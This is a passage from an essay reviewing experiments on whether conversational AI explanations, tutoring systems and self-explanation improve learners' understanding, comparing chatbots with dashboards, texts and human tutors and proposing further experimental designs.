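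One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, such as which features counted most and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would have reversed the prediction. The explanations came through a dashboard with tabs, a chatbot with clickable ready-made questions, a similar chatbot that steered people towards the features behind their own first decision, or an agent built on GPT-4 that answered typed questions.

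People with the dashboard or either clickable chatbot found the system more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the advice, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard on any measure of understanding or trust. The results therefore do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

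The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three on one measure of understanding. It compared the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decisions with the features that had counted most in the system's prediction. The measure is doubtful because someone may know what the system relied on and sensibly rely on something else.

The results on over-reliance are clearer. The table's second column covers cases where a person's first answer was right and the system's advice was wrong.

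| What people had | Kept their right answer | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Clickable chatbot | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot that steered | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four groups with explanations gave up right answers significantly more often than the group without explanations. The GPT-4 group, which had the most flexible conversation, took the longest and was least able to resist bad advice, giving up right answers significantly more often than the dashboard group. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

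However, as He and colleagues describe them, these chatbots supplied explanations on request and did not test what people had understood. The experiment is evidence against adding a chat window to a set of explanations, but it is weaker evidence about a system that checks for misunderstandings and adapts to them.

### Conversations that add information

In another experiment, conversation did improve understanding. For *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 people who had never been involved in XAI research and showed them explanations that marked the parts of a picture that had mattered most to an image classifier. To test whether participants could interpret these, the researchers showed them explanations from three classifiers that had labelled the same pictures identically, and asked them to choose the one that would be most accurate on new pictures.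 The better classifiers' explanations marked features distinctive of the object, so people who understood the explanations could tell which classifier to choose.

Everyone took the test twice. In between, 20 people discussed an explanation with EMCEE, an agent trained for this, and 20 discussed one with LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was built on. The other 20 reviewed an explanation alone for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

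Average accuracy across the four explanation methods rose from 46 to 67 per cent with EMCEE, from 46 to 54 per cent with LLaVA-1.5, and from 45 to 47 per cent for people working alone. The improvements differed significantly between groups (p = 0.007), although only five people per group saw each method. Trust in the explanations also rose most with EMCEE.

But the people who worked alone had less to learn from. Of the 358 questions that participants asked the two agents, 87 were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is. People working alone had nowhere to look these up, and a printed glossary might have narrowed the gap. The quality of the answers seems to have mattered too. Annotators judged 80 to 87 per cent of a sample of EMCEE's replies factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70 to 77 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's.

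Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, came closer to testing what the joint view recommends. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of a program that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation left out what the interviewees wanted to know, they often made up an answer without noticing. Someone might see that a feature had lowered an applicant's score and wrongly infer how the score would change if that feature increased. An ordinary chatbot that answered questions with suitable further explanations did not reliably correct such mistakes.

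The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people. A third had only an explanation and a brief note on what it communicates, a third also had a restricted chatbot that described the explanation's limits, and a third had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without a chatbot.

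For explanations that showed how much each feature contributed to a score, accuracy was 49.3 per cent with the explanation alone, 61.5 per cent with the restricted chatbot and 76.0 per cent with the Navigator. For curves that showed how the score would change as one feature varied, the figures were 40.1, 49.2 and 72.0 per cent.

These are large gains on an unaided test, but the chatbots again supplied information that the comparison group lacked. The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so a printed list of what each explanation leaves out might have raised scores considerably. Navigator users outscored users of the restricted chatbot by 14.5 and 22.7 percentage points, although both groups had a conversation. Much of the Navigator's advantage must therefore come from the further explanations it showed, or from how it combined them with the warnings.

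### A chatbot against written answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave participants more nearly equal information. The 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a program the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. It had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. All participants saw charts of how each feature affected the program's predictions.

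During 16 practice cases, one group could ask a language-model assistant about the charts, while the other could consult written questions and answers. The researchers had based the written material on common questions from a pretest and on the topics the assistant covered. They then removed both kinds of help and gave participants new cases.

Both groups made better predictions than the program, whose average error was 121 rentals. The assistant group's average error was 101, and the written-answer group's was 98. The assistant group answered 50 per cent of questions about the program's behaviour correctly, and the written-answer group 47 per cent. On questions about where the program went wrong, they scored 34 and 31 per cent. None of these differences was significant.

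With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, and it could easily have missed a useful benefit half that size. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say they don't expect a much larger sample to change the result because the differences were so small. Participants also made only modest use of the help, so the experiment tested the offer of a conversation more than the conversation itself. Kruschel and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and plan a larger study.

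### Two kinds of dialogue about a subject

Other experiments test systems that explain a subject instead of their own output. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a language model for up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game *Quarto!*, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. The analysis covers 277 people.

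About half of the participants talked to a model instructed only to act as an explainer. The others talked to a model that was also instructed to use monitoring and scaffolding, with definitions of both. Participants rated the second version as more co-constructive (4.1 versus 3.7 on a five-point scale) and wrote more messages to it (an average of 9.3 versus 8.2).

People understood the subject no better with the detailed instructions. Average scores on 14 comprehension questions were 74.6 per cent with the detailed instructions and 75.1 per cent with the plain ones. Five further questions tested whether people could apply what they had learned, for instance in a game of *Quarto!*. Scores on these were 69.5 per cent with the detailed instructions and 67.0 per cent with the plain ones, but the difference was not significant.

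The model may have followed its instructions badly. In 14 of the conversations with detailed instructions, people signalled that they had not understood, so the model's next explanations should have been easier to read. On a standard index of text complexity, they became about 15 per cent simpler for sleep and 14 per cent simpler for black holes, but 38 per cent more complex for *Quarto!*, with wide variation within each subject. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, so a newer model might adapt more consistently.

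Both groups conversed, so the experiment compares two styles of dialogue and cannot show whether either explains better than a page of text. It does show that people can notice and appreciate an explainer's efforts to involve them without understanding any more.

### The interaction plateau

Research on tutoring systems has long compared forms of interaction. Many researchers expected tutoring to become more effective as the interaction became finer-grained, which VanLehn calls the interaction granularity hypothesis in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011). An *answer-based* tutor responds only to a student's final answer. A *step-based* tutor, such as Andes, responds to each step on the way. A *substep-based* tutor can also discuss the reasoning behind a step, and a human tutor can respond to anything.

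VanLehn tested this belief in a 2011 review of experiments. His slides for *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012) give the average effects in standard deviations of students' scores. This table compares each kind of tutoring with untutored instruction on the same content.

| Kind of tutoring | Average effect | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 165 |
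| Step-based | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human | 0.79 | 10 |

An effect of 0.76 would move an average student to about the 78th percentile of the group without tutoring, and an effect of 0.31 to about the 62nd. The low figure for substep-based tutors is misleading because it comes from different experiments with different comparison groups. In 11 direct comparisons, substep-based tutors did better than step-based ones by 0.16 on average, although none of the differences was statistically reliable on its own. Human tutors did better than step-based ones by an average of 0.21 in ten comparisons, three of them reliable. In five comparisons with substep-based tutors, human tutors did worse by an average of 0.12.

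VanLehn concluded that tutoring becomes more effective as the tutor responds to smaller parts of a student's work, and that the improvement levels off once the tutor responds to each step. He calls this the *interaction plateau*. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* gives the example of a student doing physics homework. She should learn about as much from the tutoring program Andes as from a human tutor who talks to her and can see her screen, and more from either than from a website that checks only her final answer.

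The plateau is evidence against the idea that more conversation means more understanding. The limits of old software cannot fully explain it, because human tutors could converse freely and still had little advantage over Andes and similar programs. But the plateau also supports part of the joint view. A step-based tutor responds to what the student does, even if only by turning an equation red, and this response seems to achieve most of what human tutors achieve.

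### The same physics in dialogue and in print

The comparison closest to this section's question comes from *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007), which reports seven experiments on physics problems such as the head-on collision between a truck and a car. In the tutoring conditions, students wrote an answer with reasons, then discussed its flaws with a human or a computer tutor. In the main alternative, they wrote an answer, read a text that covered the same points, and revised their answer. In both cases, they saw a model answer at the end.

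The researchers expected students to learn most from human tutors, less from computer tutors and least from text. In the first experiment, students made the same gains with all of them. Across the whole series of experiments, dialogue was reliably better than reading only when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. In that case, the advantage was large. When the material suited the students' level, reading worked about as well.

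Earlier studies suggest that what readers have to do also matters. Martha Evens and Joel Michael taught students to predict how medical events would affect the heart and circulation. Students with expert human tutors did better than students who only read a text the tutors had written on the same content. In another experiment, all students made predictions and received feedback from a computer. Those who then discussed their mistakes with the computer learned no more than those who read a printed explanation. VanLehn and colleagues similarly found across the literature that tutoring usually beat reading or watching alone, but usually had no reliable advantage when the other group also answered questions or solved problems.

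The researchers expected dialogue to work especially well in physics because it could correct students' stubborn misconceptions, such as that heavier objects exert more force. The results therefore weaken the argument from monitoring, at least for subjects in which writers already know the common mistakes. The researchers had listed almost five likely misconceptions for each problem. Nobody has such a list for a newly built heart program, so a conversation might help its users more than it helped physics students.

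A recent experiment with a much newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, partly separates the effects of adaptation from those of practice. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After mistakes, some saw only the right answer, some read a standard explanation, some read that explanation plus a few sentences about their own mistake, and some worked towards the answer in a dialogue.

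On an unaided test of the practised skills, the dialogue group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups with written explanations, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.048). It had no advantage on the two other kinds of problem, and its practice session took nearly twice as long. Tailoring the written explanation to the person's mistake made no detectable difference. This suggests that people benefited more from trying again until they got the answer right than from information that fitted their mistake. But the dialogue both adapted to people's mistakes and made them try again, and Asher and colleagues did not test a dialogue that did only one of these.

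### The strong and weak claims after the experiments

The readers in the physics experiments, like the student with her geometry book, count against the strong claim that explanation requires dialogue. They wrote and revised answers, but nobody responded to them.

The weak claim, that dialogue usually explains better than a finished text, is too broad. Evidence from tutoring supports it when the text is too hard for the reader or when the reader would otherwise only read. A patient with a leaflet is often in both situations, so the advantage is still important. It is much less clear that dialogue helps someone who has a suitable text and has to answer questions about it.

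The evidence on systems that explain their own outputs is weaker. Conversation helped in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues, but it also gave participants more information. The experiment by Kruschel and colleagues came closer to keeping the information equal but was too small to be conclusive. If people respond to a fluent agent as they did in the loan experiment, a conversation may make them more confident in a mistaken verdict even when it teaches them nothing about the program.

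### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have compared a fixed text with a conversation that covers the same content, using a current model that really adapts to the learner, and then tested learners without help. According to *The learner who does not learn* (2026), few evaluations of language-model tutors examine whether the tutor's decisions suit the learner's situation. Most score its individual moves, such as the quality of a hint.

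An experiment with the heart program could fill the gap. Engineers would first alter patients' records to find out what drives the program's verdicts, so that everyone received true information. Participants would then predict a few verdicts and give their reasons, which would reveal beliefs like the man's about cholesterol. One group would read a text about the program. A second would get the same facts in a scripted conversation, where a language model asked questions and waited for replies but continued the same way whatever people wrote. A third would also get the same facts, but the model would choose each question and explanation based on what the person had written. All three groups would spend the same amount of time.

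A day later, all participants would predict, without help, the program's outputs for new patients and identify those it was likely to get wrong. To detect a benefit as small as the one Asher and colleagues found, the researchers would need about 270 people in each group, and more to study people with a particular misconception separately.

If the third group did best, and gained most where the text failed to address a person's mistake, then adaptation would matter for the reason proposed in the joint view. If the scripted conversation worked just as well and both beat the text, the benefit would come from having to answer questions, and a worksheet could provide the same benefit. If all three groups did equally well, the hospital could use a printed leaflet instead of a conversation.

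## Do AI explanations produce learning, and who should do the explaining?

If people learn from a conversation mainly because it makes them answer questions, a system that explains everything clearly might teach less than one that gets the learner to explain. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on school and university subjects, where the thing to be explained is a physics problem or a passage of biology rather than a system's output.

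### Learners who explain to themselves

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and colleagues had students think aloud as they studied worked physics examples. The students who later solved problems best had explained more of the examples to themselves, for instance by working out why a step was allowed. This could mean that explaining helps people learn, or only that able students do more of it.

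Chi's 1994 study, *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, gave better evidence. Her team asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each line of a text about blood circulation, while 10 others read the text twice. The pupils who explained improved more. Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) add in *Learning from human tutoring* that the pupils who made more relevant inferences learned more.

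A request to explain can be very short. In an example from LearnLab's *Prompting*, a student reads that renal circulation takes blood through the kidneys and back to the heart, and asks why it goes to the kidneys. The tutor only asks her to elaborate. She then says she doesn't understand why one part of the circulation should relate directly to the kidneys, which states more exactly what puzzles her, though it doesn't answer her question.

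Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger tested the idea in classrooms with a program that taught geometry. In *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy* (2002), some students had to give the geometrical principle behind each step, and the program checked it. Others only solved the problems. Those who gave reasons were later better at explaining their solutions and at solving unfamiliar problems. In one of the two experiments, both groups had about the same amount of time, so the students who explained their steps solved fewer problems, but they still learned more.

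*Inducing Self-Explanation* (2018), a meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues, combined 69 comparisons and found that prompting people to explain raised their scores by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. That would move an average learner to about the 71st percentile of the group without prompts. But explaining usually takes longer than reading, so part of the benefit may come from extra study time.

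### Tutors who stop explaining

A learner might still benefit from a tutor's explanations as well as their own. Chi and colleagues examined what tutors' explanations contribute. In their first study, 11 tutors helped students through an 86-sentence text on circulation. The tutors made an average of 327 explanatory statements for every 14 questions a student asked. After about a third of the sentences, the tutor began explaining as soon as the student had turned the page.

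Students whose tutors explained more gained more shallow knowledge, but not more deep knowledge. The researchers think the explanations helped by repeating the text, putting it into everyday language and adding facts about disease. The tutors did not seem to tailor them to what the student had misunderstood.

Chi's 1996 analysis of one physics student's tutoring helps explain why. The student had seven misconceptions and lost only two. When the student showed confusion on one problem, the tutor ignored it five times out of six and carried on with a prepared plan. Chi also suggests that tutors' questions and feedback can teach a student to follow a template for solving problems without understanding it well.

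In their second study, Chi and colleagues told the tutors to prompt the students instead of explaining or giving feedback. The students learned just as much. They did more of the reasoning themselves and read more of the text, although poor readers learned less from the reading.

The two kinds of tutoring were equally effective, which doesn't show that prompting is better, though the result is often read that way. The students also had a text that explained circulation, so the study shows only that they could do without a second explanation from the tutor.

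### When a given explanation helps

In their 2008 review, *Why Instructional Explanations Often Do Not Work*, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl argue that an explanation should fit what the learner already knows, focus on concepts and principles, connect with what she is doing at that moment, and leave her some thinking to do. A tutor who explains each sentence as the learner reads does not meet most of these conditions.

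The timing of an explanation seems to matter a good deal. Chi and colleagues describe an analysis of two professional physics tutors that found no overall relationship between the tutors' explanations and what their students learned. Students were more likely to learn a rule if they had made a mistake and realised it. An explanation may therefore help less if it comes before the learner has noticed a problem.

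Simply demonstrating the solution can be worse. VanLehn and colleagues cite a 1975 study by David Wood and David Middleton in which three tutors showed children how to put everything together and then asked them to do the same. Wood and Middleton called the result "disastrous".

Self-explanation has limits too, because a beginner may not know enough to explain anything. LearnLab's *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?* describes an experiment that compared self-explanation with ready-made explanations. The hypothesis was that underprepared students would learn more when given the explanation. This is the assistance dilemma again, and it suggests that who should explain depends on the learner.

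### Answers with and without explanations

Language models can supply explanations at any time and in any quantity, which makes the old question more pressing. For SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. They concluded that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, although neither use helps or harms consistently.

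Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested explanations without a chatbot. Adults recruited online practised mathematics problems and read explanations that GPT-4 had written beforehand. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, appears to describe this experiment. It reports that people who read an explanation did better on later questions than people who saw only the right answer, and that they gained most if they had tried the problem before reading.

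The practice scores alone would have been misleading. People who saw the answer before trying a problem got 85 to 90 per cent right during practice, but those who had also read explanations got between 50 and 60 per cent on the later test.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse version of this gap in Turkish high schools. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. These students did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

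Another experiment suggests that chatbots should not always withhold answers. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026) in which 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5 on their work. Some got the right answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement, questions and hints first. The second group reported more mental effort and felt more independent, but the first group scored higher on the test.

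One possible reason is that the students in Cao's experiment had already submitted an answer when they received feedback, whereas the Turkish students could ask for a solution before trying anything. An explanation that comes after an attempt doesn't replace the learner's own effort. This fits the online experiment, but it isn't settled, because Walker and colleagues also report research in which requiring college students to attempt a task before using AI brought no significant benefit.

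### A chatbot for studying or for writing the essay

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied what happens when students can use a chatbot however they like, as most can. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. Everyone then took a test without help.

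Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, on a second unaided test, they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this smaller gain could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both groups rated their own knowledge about equally after studying.

Some of the immediate gain may not be learning. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the effect. When the researchers left out students who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later result is more trustworthy, though less precise.

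The researchers also read the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it only as an aid to their own work, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9 per cent had it do the work for them. The rest mostly did both. A week later, the students who had used it as an aid were 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the students without AI. Those who had it do the work had been 0.29 ahead on the first test but were now 0.24 behind.

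That pattern is what one would expect if learning depends on the learner's own effort, but the numbers are small. About 70 students used the ChatGPT account, so 9 per cent is roughly six people. The students also chose how to use it, and those who hand an essay over to ChatGPT may already care less about the topic.

Experiments that assign people to different ways of using the same tool give firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, in which researchers steered learners with, for example, written advice or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, learners who had to do more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher afterwards. The other two found no difference in scores.

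### Hints, human tutors and LearnLM

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, Eedi's platform offered either a pre-written hint, a typed conversation with a human tutor, or a typed conversation with LearnLM. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw them.

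| Help after a mistake | Same question right on the second try | First question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils who talked to a human tutor did 26 points better than pupils who got a hint when correcting the mistake they had just made, but less than 5 points better on the next topic. Some of the tutors' help may have worked like Andes's last hint about the Porsche, which ensured only that the student got one step right.

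Pupils tutored by LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher on the next topic than those tutored by humans, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 better, so the advantage may be real but the trial can't establish it. A human tutor also supervised LearnLM, so the trial didn't test it on its own. Supervisors sent about three-quarters of its messages with little or no change. When they stepped in, it was most often to change the pace, because the model kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One supervisor described LearnLM probing an answer further when the child only wanted to leave.

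A model can evidently require too much explanation. Because the supervisors edited LearnLM's output, nobody knows how well these pupils would have learned from it alone.

### StudentBench

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors without supervisors and on a much larger scale. They analysed results from 2,383 people preparing for questions like those in the GRE, an American admission test for graduate study. The company Handshake AI funded the study, and the participants came from Handshake's own platform.

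Each person took a test of 27 mathematical or verbal questions and spent about five minutes reviewing mistakes. For the next hour, most people had a typed lesson with one of 13 AI tutors, which planned the lesson, set practice problems and answered questions. A smaller group instead had a video lesson with an experienced human tutor, and a control group watched videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second test with new questions and no help.

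After adjustment for starting scores, people with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group, or between one and two extra right answers out of 27. The control group gained 7.8 points, presumably from reviewing mistakes and from taking a similar test two hours earlier. So more than half of the improvement among people with AI tutors would probably have happened without tutoring.

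The study's main claim is that AI and human tutors were equally effective. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a small study may fail to find a difference that exists. Northcutt and colleagues used an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. They chose a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 points, and asked whether the data ruled out any larger difference in either direction:

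−4.09 < average gain with AI − average gain with human tutors < 4.09

Passing the test requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin. The difference was −0.58 points, with an interval from −2.18 to 1.03, which meets this requirement (p = 0.015).

"Equivalent" here means that the difference fell within the margin, which is wide compared with what tutoring achieved. A human tutor could have been 4 points better, two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over unrelated videos, and still have counted as equivalent. However, the interval makes a human advantage of more than about 2 points unlikely.

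The result is less certain for each subject separately. Equivalence held for mathematics but not for verbal questions, where people with human tutors gained about 2.2 points more. Only 140 sessions had human tutors, and 102 of those were linked by shared tutors or students, so they provide much less evidence than 140 independent sessions would. The main analysis accounts for this, but a simpler check, which grouped the sessions by tutor and ignored starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either subject.

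### Better teaching without more learning

The most interesting result for explanation is that the AI tutors differed from one another. Fifty-one expert tutors compared their lesson plans and practice problems, and clearly preferred some models' work to others'. Northcutt and colleagues also searched the transcripts for habits that earlier research recommends, such as asking students to explain. The models differed in these habits too, though models from the same company behaved alike.

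Yet the study did not detect a difference in how much people learned from the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects (p = 0.755), and students taught by models that ranked low on teaching quality still gained about as much as those with human tutors. Students disputed about 11 per cent of the answers to GPT-5.4 mini's mathematics problems, the highest rate of any tutor, but its students gained 13.0 points, compared with 14.9 for students with human tutors.

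Average gains were also no larger with AI tutors that asked for explanations more often. The six tutors that asked most often did so at least once in 69 to 99 per cent of their sessions, and the other six did so in 47 to 57 per cent. The average gain was 13.8 points in both groups.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that an AI tutor should mainly get the learner to explain. A session counted if the tutor asked the student to explain something even once in an hour, whether or not the student gave a proper explanation. The tutors also differed in many other ways, and the gain for each is uncertain by more than 2 points either way. A moderate benefit from explaining could easily have gone unnoticed.

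Northcutt and colleagues suspect that practice matters more. In mathematics, people whose tutors replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more. Getting ten more problems right at the first attempt was associated with gaining 5.6 more points. But fast learners would get more problems right anyway, so practice may not have caused the gain. Reply time was essentially unrelated to average gain across the 12 tutors, but the two should have been related if speed were an important cause.

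The researchers acknowledge that no group spent the hour on practice problems alone. The 6.15 points are therefore the combined effect of every difference between an hour with a tutor and an hour of unrelated videos. Someone working through GRE problems with an answer key might have gained nearly as much.

### What the comparisons isolate

Each of these trials changed something different, and most changed several things at once.

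| Comparison | What differed between the groups |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: explanation against answer alone | A delivered explanation, and the time to read it |
| Bastani and colleagues: hints against an ordinary chatbot | Access to full solutions, and guidance from teachers |
| Chi and colleagues: prompting tutors against explaining tutors | The tutor's explanations and feedback, and how much the student had to say |
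| Contractor and Reyes: AI allowed against AI forbidden | A chatbot that students could use for any purpose |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*: conversation against hint | Dialogue, extra information and extra time |
| Northcutt and colleagues: AI tutor against unrelated videos | Explanation, dialogue, practice and an hour's work on the subject |

Only the experiment by Kumar and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the explanation itself. Adding a model's explanation to the right answer improved later performance, which is encouraging. But the experiment didn't compare reading the explanation with another activity, such as having people explain the answer themselves.

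Another trial in the Stanford review suggests that a tutor's words may achieve little unless the learner has to act on them. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle schools. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The study found no significant improvement overall on a later test. Walker and colleagues find no good evidence yet on whether any AI tool produces lasting gains.

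### Explaining a program to oneself

A pupil can explain circulation to herself because her text contains most of what she needs, but the heart program's verdict contains much less for its user to work with. If the program prompted the doctor to work out why it had flagged the man with chest pain, she would have to rely on her medical knowledge, and her answer might not be the program's actual reason. She might also believe that answer more firmly than if she had read it, because she had worked it out herself.

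Somebody, then, has to supply facts about a system before self-explanation can help a user understand its output. A tutor for the heart program could show the doctor the program's verdicts on several practice patients and ask her to explain the pattern before she predicts the next verdict. The experiments on school subjects suggest this is worth trying, but they don't show that it works.

### A design that would tell the causes apart

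The simplest way to separate explanation from practice and from the learner's own effort is to vary them independently. Everyone would spend an hour on the same set of mathematics problems, attempting each one before seeing the right answer. Researchers would assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | No request to explain | Learner explains each answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer only** | Practice (P) | Self-explanation (S) |
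| **Right answer and a model's explanation** | Explanation (E) | Both (B) |

A week later everyone would take a test without help, including problems of a kind they had not practised. If the letters stand for the groups' average scores, E − P is the benefit of reading the model's explanations, and S − P is the benefit of explaining for oneself. Whether the two work together depends on this quantity:

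B − E − S + P

If the interaction between reading and writing explanations is positive, each makes the other more effective, but if it is negative, one partly replaces the other, and a tutor that both gives explanations and asks for them is wasting some of the learner's time. Because the hour is fixed, people who read or write explanations would get through fewer problems, so the comparison would include the effect of that lost practice.

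A fifth group would work through the problems in conversation with a model. The model would give the same explanations and ask learners for their own, but it would adapt its explanations and requests to what each learner wrote. If this group did better than group B, the adaptation or the dialogue would have helped.

The combined effect is harder to measure than either benefit alone, so the experiment would have to be large. Detecting a combined effect of 0.24 standard deviations would require about 540 people in each group, or 2,700 altogether, which is not many more than StudentBench had. The researchers should also record how much people knew beforehand, since beginners may do best in group E and more advanced learners in group S. If no other group did better than group P, the learning would be coming from practice, and a set of problems with an answer key could replace the tutor.
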